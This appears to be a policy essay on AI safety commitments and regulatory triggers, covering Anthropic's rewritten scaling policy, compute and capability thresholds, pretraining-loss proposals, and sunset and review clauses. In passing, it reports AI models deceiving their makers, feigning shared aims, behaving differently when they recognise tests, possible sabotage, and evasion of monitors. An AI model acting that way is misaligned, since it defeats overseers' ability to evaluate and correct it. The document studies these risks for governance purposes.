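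Anthropic gave three main reasons: the tests were too ambiguous to make a public case for stopping, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. On the last point, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes security against the most capable state attackers in a study as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

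A further reason was that Anthropic had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it could have forced a very expensive pause. Any trigger that a company runs on itself has this problem. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said he felt this pressure, though he does not think it led to any unreasonable decisions.

The old policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" for any model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing aims of its own. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed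 the threshold and kept only a much higher one for automated research, recommending that developers who reach it make a strong argument for safety.

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the rewrite, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal to governments, unlike a published report of high risk. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic's example. They also said that a company that blames its difficulties on a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation.

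Williams and Freund later came to a more favourable view, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the 2024 version also allowed this whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund had always thought a pause was unlikely. They concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it will not follow.

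That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it does little for anyone who was relying on the promise. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were careless. It now starts from looser ones and tightens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. In exchange, it publishes a "Risk Report" every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. It has met some of these goals. For example, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons classifiers in October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic chose the goals itself and judges its own progress.

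On 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up the promise to pause, Anthropic put off its next model release by six weeks to improve its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), and Amodei said the delay could be longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. The share price rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so investors did not seem to mind. A leading company can therefore withstand a short delay, and may choose one without a rule that requires it. However, a six-week wait before release is a much smaller sacrifice than a halt to training, and the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

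### What the companies promise now

The table compares the three companies' first promises about missing safeguards with later versions.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training or deployment of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, except in an extreme emergency (2023) | A duty to delay only in certain competitive situations (version 3.4, July 2026) |
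| OpenAI | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high", both measured after safeguards (2023) | Safeguards before release at High capability and also during development at Critical, adjustable if a rival releases a high-risk system (version 2, April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Development or deployment on hold, or additional protocols, if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready (2024) | Adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones (2025) |

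Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still in force on 2 December 2026. Its duty to delay applies only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic must delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. In a close race with even one careless rival, neither condition holds, and the company says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

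The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they justify going ahead partly by citing the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, must also approve. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for it.

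OpenAI still uses its 2025 framework. In May 2026 it published a separate document on how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union, in which it wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's original text was the most flexible of the three. It listed possible safeguards without specifying which ones a given threshold required, and the phrase "or implement additional protocols" let the company respond to a crossed threshold with, for example, more precise tests. All three companies now make at least some of their commitments depend on what their rivals do.

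### Would the thresholds of 2020 have stopped anything?

Some critics think companies keep setting their thresholds just beyond what their newest models can do. They propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, which would hold companies to the thresholds a careful person would have written down in 2020. Such a person might well have called for a halt if an AI deceived its makers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since behaved in ways that at least resemble this, but no company has halted. The critics want companies to stop now, until safety researchers agree on what precautions are needed and the companies have put them in place. They think companies should stop when a system looks as if it might be dangerous, so it matters little to them whether a model has clearly crossed a threshold.

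One problem with this test is that nobody made these promises, and a list written today will tend to include things models are already known to have done. The imagined thresholds also fail Karnofsky's criteria. A model can deceive people in an experiment and still be far too weak to cause a disaster, so deception alone is a good reason to investigate but not to stop an industry.

Defenders of if-then commitments add that a halt in 2023 would have prevented almost no catastrophic risk and would have done harm, because safety researchers have learned a lot from the models built since. This is easier to say in hindsight, and a rule has to work without hindsight, since people in 2023 did not know that the next few generations of models would be survivable.

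Promises that a company actually made are a better test, and three of Anthropic's thresholds have a clear history. Anthropic introduced the safeguards it had promised for the weapons-advice threshold. It turned the self-copying threshold into a checkpoint, and it dropped the threshold for entry-level research soon after it had trouble ruling out that capability. Karnofsky did warn in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in use might look ill-conceived within a year or two, and a company that never revised its thresholds would be ignoring what it had learned. But it is hard to tell whether a revision reflects new knowledge or avoids an inconvenient duty, especially when the company makes it just as the duty is about to apply. The critics are therefore right to distrust thresholds that the company alone can move, even if their list from 2020 proves little.

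### If-then rules for governments

Critics also say that nobody has proposed a workable if-then rule for a government, or worked out how a capability test result would trigger a legal duty. Meanwhile, legislators have proposed more direct measures, such as liability for harm and moratoriums on data centres. The critics also think that company frameworks absorbed talented people who could have campaigned for such measures.

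Defenders reply that campaigns for an outright pause have achieved even less, and that the method of testing for dangerous abilities and matching them with safeguards has already influenced legislation. Anthropic cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as examples, all of which require leading developers to produce and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. These rules make it harder for a company to have no commitment at all. But a duty to publish a framework is different from a public trigger, because the company still largely chooses the thresholds and the responses.

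Advocates have sketched such rules since about 2023, with a regulator that hires outside testers and judges the evidence itself. One version would fine a company that released a model without extra checks if the model later turned out to have a dangerous capability, which would give companies a reason to look for it properly. Anthropic now recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Amodei has outlined legislation that would combine risk assessments, testing and audits with limits on the speed of development.

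These are still outlines, and the critics are right that turning a test into a legal duty is the hard part. In September 2024 Karnofsky thought governments might be able to base regulations on proven commitments in about two years. That time has passed, and the tests are still too ambiguous for most of what he had in mind. Anthropic could act on an ambiguous result in May 2025 because it didn't need anyone else's agreement. A regulator that blocked a product on the same evidence would have to defend the decision against a company with strong reasons to contest it.

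## What should a trigger measure?

A regulator who blocks a product will want evidence that is hard to dispute, but the numbers that are easiest to establish, such as how much computing went into a model, are a fairly poor guide to what the model can do. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise legislators to decide what a policy is for before choosing a threshold. The draft listed three practical considerations: how early the value can be determined, whether it is measurable, and whether an outsider can verify it. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Arnold and Bernardo recommended four more, including how closely an indicator tracks the risk and how hard it is to evade.

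The table applies four tests drawn from these lists to the main candidates.

| Indicator | Does it track danger? | When is it known? | Can an outsider check it? | How can a company game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less well each year | Before training | With access to company records | By training more efficiently, or copying a larger model |
| Company revenue or spending | Weakly | Before training | Mostly, from audited accounts | By splitting the business |
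| Dangerous-capability tests | Closely, for the danger tested | After training | With access to the model | By testing half-heartedly |
| Composite index | General ability only | After training | Yes, for released models | With difficulty |
| Pretraining loss | General ability, in part | Midway through training | Only from inside | Easily and cheaply |
| AI's share of AI research | Closely, for runaway progress | As the research happens | Only from inside | By choosing a flattering definition |
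| Incident counts | Directly, but late | After use | In part | By not looking, or not reporting |

### Compute and company size

Lawmakers have relied mostly on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26.

Training compute is an attractive trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

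Arnold and Bernardo favoured compute thresholds in April 2025. At the time, compute correlated strongly with advanced capabilities, and a company could usually tell whether it was above or below a threshold. They also listed developments that might make such thresholds obsolete: more efficient training, models that use more compute when they answer, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

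On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's most detailed account yet of how its models have improved. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above that number, according to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

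The figure covers every stage of training, as a commenter noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so Anthropic has not simply moved the computing to a later stage. Someone replied that "most" still allows for the largest models to have used more.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 FLOPs of training compute, so any duty they attach to individual models will miss some of the most capable ones on the market. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. It believes the change would affect it more than most of its rivals because it trains more efficiently than they do.

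A lower threshold would help only for a while. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the European threshold.

The disclosure also shows that outsiders can badly misjudge training compute. They had generally overestimated Anthropic's, and a regulator relying on their figures would have thought the law covered models that it didn't. An inspector with access to company records would get a more accurate figure.

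Compute is still useful as a first filter. Arnold and Bernardo suggest pairing it with capability tests, so that compute, which is easy to measure, determines which models need testing, and the test results determine which duties apply. The compute threshold can be set low, because a false alarm leads only to a round of tests.

Some laws also consider the developer. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is a good guide to which developers can afford to comply, but a poor measure of danger, since a start-up with an excellent model and few customers would not face those duties.

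Research spending would be a better measure. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic data use so much of it. A company's total research compute may therefore remain informative even if the size of its largest training run does not. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) similarly proposes a class of "systemically important" laboratories whose duties depend on their whole footprint rather than on any single model.

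Arnold and Bernardo preferred compute thresholds to developer-level ones in 2025, but Kaplan's figures weaken that judgement. Their advice about small firms is still good. Legislators can exempt these firms or give them lighter duties instead of raising the threshold for everybody.

### Why capability tests are running out

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, and their results stay relevant when training methods change. But nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then the developer may already be using it internally.

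An easy test can show that a model is below a threshold only while the model fails it, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests. Once a model passes the easy tests, its developer needs a harder test that the model might still fail. Harder tests are slow and expensive to make. The tasks may take a skilled person days or weeks, experts have to attempt them first to show how hard they are, and graders may disagree about what counts as success.

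If-then commitments depend on capability evaluations, but Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that these evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them. The problem now extends beyond biology. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

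A legislature could work around the lack of tests by reversing the burden of proof. Strict duties would apply unless the developer could rule out the dangerous capability, which is roughly the rule Anthropic followed in May 2025. This would work for a time, but if nobody can rule out the capability for any leading model, the trigger will fire for all of them and the law will become a standing requirement for frontier developers. Supporters of hedging might welcome that, but the legislature would no longer be waiting for evidence before imposing strict duties.

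### Combining tests into an index

An index makes fuller use of the tests that already exist. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method also used to design exams. In the usual version, each model has an ability θ, each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a, and the model's expected score is

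1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 149 should score 71%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 100, the two stronger models would score 98% and 99%, so the test would barely distinguish them. Statisticians can estimate all these numbers together, which lets them compare models that took different tests and extend the scale upwards by adding harder benchmarks.

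The index is limited as a trigger because it measures general ability rather than danger. A specialised biology model could have a modest overall score and still be more dangerous than models that score higher. Anthropic's internal version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. Epoch has also changed its method, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new model gives better estimates of uncertainty, which a regulator would need to decide what to do about a score just below the threshold. But a law that set a threshold score would have to specify the version of the index.

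The largest gap is between released and unreleased models. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model in early December 2026, scored 179.4 on the internal index, according to 机器之心. An unreleased model from September had reached 181.8, and one from November reached 186.3. A trigger set at 180 would have fired in September if it covered unreleased models, but would still not have fired by early December if it covered only released ones.

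### The argument over pretraining loss

Kaplan's article is mainly about another indicator, pretraining loss. Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This is where it learns to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant.

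Loss measures how well the model predicts text before the second stage. At each point in a text that the model has not seen, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the average of these values, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2.5 and 2 in these examples.

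In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits for developers based partly on loss, and published the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, and models do not reach the best possible loss as soon as they reach the maximum score on a benchmark. Loss might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

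Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's losses. He set both companies' figures beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

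Each company measures loss on its own text, so the Claude losses cannot be compared with OpenAI's. Using the same text would not be enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the second model's loss per token will be about 23% lower. Developers could avoid this particular problem by measuring loss per character.

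Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. The three Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, but the last scored ten points higher than the first. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

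The second objection is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse. It can change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or measure the loss on oddly formatted text. None of these changes has to harm the finished product, and customers do not pay for a low loss. To look worse on a capability index, by contrast, a company has to sell a worse product or report false results, which auditors have a better chance of catching. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could game a loss limit, though they think a requirement to write an acceptable safety case would be even easier to game.

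Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments. If an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training will amplify the mistake. As evidence, he cites audit scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) in four models that went through the same round of later training. The scores fell as model size increased, from 3.19 for the smallest model to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for the largest.

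The evidence is thin because it comes from four models at one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. OpenAI has also found an opposing effect. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or a program to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the models used as monitors will improve as well. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

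His first objection is much better supported, and Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal. The objection rules out a trigger based on loss alone, but not one that combines loss with something else, and both men favour a combination.

Kaplan's mix keeps loss as an early warning and adds three measures:

- a general capability score, such as the Epoch index, taken after all training is finished
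- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far humans are still involved

A general capability score would catch gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses. A test for a specific danger would detect what neither loss nor a general score can show. Kaplan also proposes that embedded evaluators test models that the public cannot use.

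### Research done by AI

The last measure in Kaplan's mix relates to the fear behind many calls for early restriction, that AI will begin to build its own successors. This measure is hard to define. Suppose coding takes up 40% of researchers' time, AI now does 90% of the coding instantly, and nothing else has changed. The company could truthfully report that AI writes 90% of its code, but the same research would still take 64% as long as before, so research would be only about 1.6 times as fast. The company would meet a trigger set at "90% of code" but not one set at "twice the speed". It could also lower AI's apparent share of the work by having a person approve each piece.

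Good access to a company does not guarantee a clear measurement either. METR had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. A regulator could require a company to disclose such evidence in confidence, but it would then face the same uncertainty.

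### Counting incidents

Harm that has already happened is easier to agree on. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events, because even a perfectly designed policy will not prevent all harm, and existing regulators may have the power to deal with the problems reported. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

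A raw count of incidents is a poor trigger. It rises when more people use AI, even if each use is as safe as before, so a regulator needs the rate per use. It also rises when companies look harder for problems, so a rule that punished high counts would reward the companies that looked least. More fundamentally, a count doesn't protect against a danger whose first instance is a catastrophe, though it suits frequent, smaller harms such as fraud.

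Near misses and shared weaknesses are more useful measures for the larger dangers. Mehta suggests an alert when the same method of defeating a model's safeguards works at two or more laboratories within one reporting period. The alert could go off before anyone had used the method to do serious harm, and no single company could notice the pattern on its own.

### Measuring speed

All the thresholds so far are levels. A trigger can also respond to how fast a level is rising, on the theory that a sudden surge gives everyone less time to adapt. Mehta's Capability Surge Index, modelled on an indicator used in banking, is the most developed proposal of this kind. It begins with a score for each model:

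effective compute at risk = C × A × R

Here C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. The index sums the recent rate of change in this score across the leading laboratories. Mehta adds two faster signals: whether any model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold declared in advance, and how steeply scores are rising on tests of autonomous work.

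Safety requirements would tighten when the index rises and relax when progress slows. Officials would have to respond to the index in public and give their reasons, but they would make the final decision on any change. Mehta argues that a moving threshold is harder to game than a fixed one, because a company cannot easily time its releases to stay just below it.

A weakness of the formula is that it measures both A and R relative to the current leader, so the most autonomous model always has an A of 1. If every laboratory's models became twice as autonomous, A would not change, and the main part of the index would not reflect the increase unless effective compute also rose. Otherwise, only the two supplementary signals could reveal it.

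A trigger based on the speed of AI progress also requires choosing which speed to measure. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before, by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. The Epoch index did not speed up nearly as much. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of the four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. A regulator could therefore choose a measure that shows acceleration or one that does not.

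Even a clear acceleration can have a less alarming explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The second change looks much like the first, which came with the introduction of large-scale reinforcement learning. Many people attribute the second change to AI helping with the research, but Anthropic may have adopted the same method later. Mehta concedes that the surge index cannot distinguish a general acceleration from racing between companies or the spread of an idea.

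Another reason not to rely on speed alone is that a very dangerous model remains dangerous if progress then stops, so relaxing controls during the lull would be a mistake. Mehta's design partly guards against this by tightening the controls as soon as a model fails a danger test, whatever the trend.

### Keeping thresholds up to date

Any fixed threshold will become obsolete, and Arnold and Bernardo think legislators should expect this by default. It could prove too low if large models turn out to be harmless, or too high if small ones become dangerous. Yet the final draft of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, allowed its thresholds to be updated only for inflation. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace the indicator as well as the number. After Kaplan's disclosure, the power to replace the indicator looks more important, because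 repeatedly lowering a compute threshold would cover more and more ordinary models while still measuring the wrong quantity.

Companies object that changing thresholds makes planning difficult, and legislators worry that an agency will extend its own powers. Arnold and Bernardo propose limiting what an update can do. A clause in the law could limit its scope to the most advanced models, or to those that materially increase a named risk. An agency could then replace compute with a capability score, but it could not use a law about catastrophes to regulate ordinary chatbots. The agency would also need enough experts to do the work, and companies would need notice and a chance to comment. The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission some of this flexibility, letting it amend the compute threshold and designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

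A legislature could instead define the threshold relative to the frontier, for example by covering the ten most capable models. Such a rule needs no updating, but it will always apply to ten models, even if none of them is dangerous.

The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier propose a trigger that measures the cost of complying with the law. Under an "automatability trigger", a rule takes effect once AI can do the compliance work cheaply enough. For example, a legislature might pass a law now that requires detailed safety documentation only once AI tools can prepare it for less than a set price. This addresses the complaint that early rules are expensive, especially for small firms, and it uses the same AI progress that creates the need for regulation.

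This trigger does not track danger, so the danger could arrive before the trigger is met. Somebody would also have to decide when an automated document was good enough, and companies that disliked the rule would have a reason to say the tools were not ready. The idea suits duties that consist mostly of paperwork, such as record-keeping and reporting. It cannot help much with a duty to halt training or withhold a model, because the main cost there is lost business, which AI does not reduce.

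## How do sunset clauses, review clauses and sandboxes let rules change?

The power to replace an outdated indicator has no effect unless somebody uses it. Legislators commonly make that more likely with sunset clauses, review clauses and regulatory sandboxes, which all make a rule provisional so that evidence can change it later. These tools rely mostly on set dates. A date is much easier to determine than the danger of an AI model, but it may fall long before or after the useful evidence arrives.

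Sunset clauses, review clauses and sandboxes differ in what happens if nobody acts. A law with a sunset clause expires on its set date. A law with a review clause stays as it is, even if the review is late or ignored. When a sandbox trial ends, the participating firm has to obey the ordinary rule again. Legislatures are often deadlocked, so the default takes effect in many cases.

### Laws that expire

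A sunset clause means that a law's supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would need a majority to repeal it. If one chamber of a parliament wants the law and the other does not, the law will therefore expire if it has a sunset clause and stay in force if it doesn't.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that legislators should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognised risk. They know least about such a risk at the start, so their first attempt will probably contain mistakes, and an expiry date lets them decide in stages. It also gives them some leverage over the agencies and companies that hold most of the information, because anyone who wants a renewal has to make the case for it. But the legislature must spend time passing the same law again, and each renewal gives lobbyists another opportunity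 to influence it.

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás defended sunset clauses and experimental laws in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). Experimental laws apply to a limited group for a limited time so that legislators can study the results before extending the rules to everyone. Critics say that both undermine legal certainty, since people cannot plan around a rule that may vanish. Ranchordás thinks legislators can largely meet this objection by announcing the end date and evaluation criteria in advance, and a permanent rule that no longer fits the technology isn't very predictable either. Experimental laws also treat similar people differently, which she considers acceptable only if the difference is temporary and serves a real experiment.

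An AI company that doubts whether a security requirement will still exist in three years has a reason to put off building the secure data centre that the requirement calls for.

Evidence on whether sunset clauses end laws is mixed. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, for example, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. It gave new expiry dates to the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another and orders for business records. It then renewed those two several times with little change.

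In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using the business-records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the provision came up for renewal in June 2015, its supporters lacked the votes to renew it unchanged. It lapsed for about a day before Congress restored it in a form that ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 Congress failed to agree on another renewal, and the remaining temporary provisions expired.

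Most of the temporary powers became permanent at the first opportunity, as sceptics of sunset clauses would predict. The expiry date helped in 2015 by forcing a vote that the provision's supporters would have preferred to avoid. But the information that changed the vote came from a leak, not from any review the Act required. The final expiry resulted from a political disagreement, so it is weak evidence of whether the powers were still useful.

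American states have tried sunsets on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, putting state agencies up for termination on a schedule, and some three dozen states had such laws within about five years. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of staff time and mostly closed minor bodies. Texas kept its law, and its reviews still regularly lead to changes in how agencies work. Sunsets seem better at prompting amendments than terminations.

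A sunset would make an early restriction on AI more acceptable to people who favour resilience, since their main worry is that such restrictions will outlast any reason for them. Carlsmith suggests sunsets for this purpose. However, a sunset can also end a safety rule while it is still needed. Suppose a legislature passes a five-year licensing law in 2027, and a model with alarming abilities appears in 2031. Everyone might then want some kind of law, but if the two chambers disagree about the details, the existing one will lapse in 2032 anyway. Legislators could reduce this danger by combining the sunset with a trigger, so that the law expires only if an expert body certifies that no model has crossed a specified threshold. That would bring back the difficulties of measurement, but if the body couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, the law would stay in force.

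### Reviews in Europe and California

A review clause avoids the risk that a rule lapses by accident, but it creates a weaker incentive to act. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has several review clauses. The European Commission must consider once a year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, are subject to stricter duties. The Commission must also report on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that.

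The Commission can make some changes itself through delegated acts. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can use this power to revise the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold for general-purpose models, but banning another practice requires a new law. The power lasts for five years and, unlike a rule with a sunset clause, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

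California's SB 53 is more cautious. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still fit the technology. It sends its recommendations to the legislature, which must pass an amendment to change them. The first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. Less than a month before that deadline, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fall below the law's compute threshold, so the review clause isn't working if the department doesn't address that threshold.

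The European arrangement can respond faster, but the Californian one keeps elected legislators in control. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper from the Tony Blair Institute, recommended delegating thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats mostly to regulators with enough resources, because the technology and the methods of testing it change too quickly for primary legislation. That is sensible for technical details, but an agency that can redefine which companies a law covers has a good deal of power, so the limits on updates that Arnold and Bernardo propose would be important.

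### What changed in the EU in 2026

The largest revision of the EU's AI Act so far came through an ordinary amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, rather than through the Act's review clauses. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

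The Commission originally proposed a trigger: the duties for high-risk uses would have applied six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, after twelve months. Each set of duties also had a final date on which it would apply even without that confirmation. Legislators dropped the trigger and kept the final dates, which companies can plan around. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses, instead of 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, instead of 2 August 2027.

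The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the original high-risk duties would have begun.

The amendments also tightened the Act in one respect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendments did not suspend existing duties for general-purpose models. The rules closest to the debate about catastrophic risk therefore stayed in force.

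Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU mostly gave itself more time. She has a point, because the high-risk duties had never applied, so nobody had evidence about whether they worked. Legislators changed the dates because the preparations were late. Still, the episode suggests that the EU can amend a major law in about eight months when a deadline is close and most governments want the same thing. That is quick for legislation, though longer than the interval between many recent generations of AI models. Companies may also expect the next deadline to move and prepare less for it.

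### Paying for the evidence in advance

The quality of a review depends on the evidence available to the reviewers. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen described a more ambitious approach, planned adaptive regulation. The government commits from the start to revising the rule as knowledge improves and to producing that knowledge, with a budget and a schedule. They surveyed American health, safety and environmental rules and found only a few that included both commitments.

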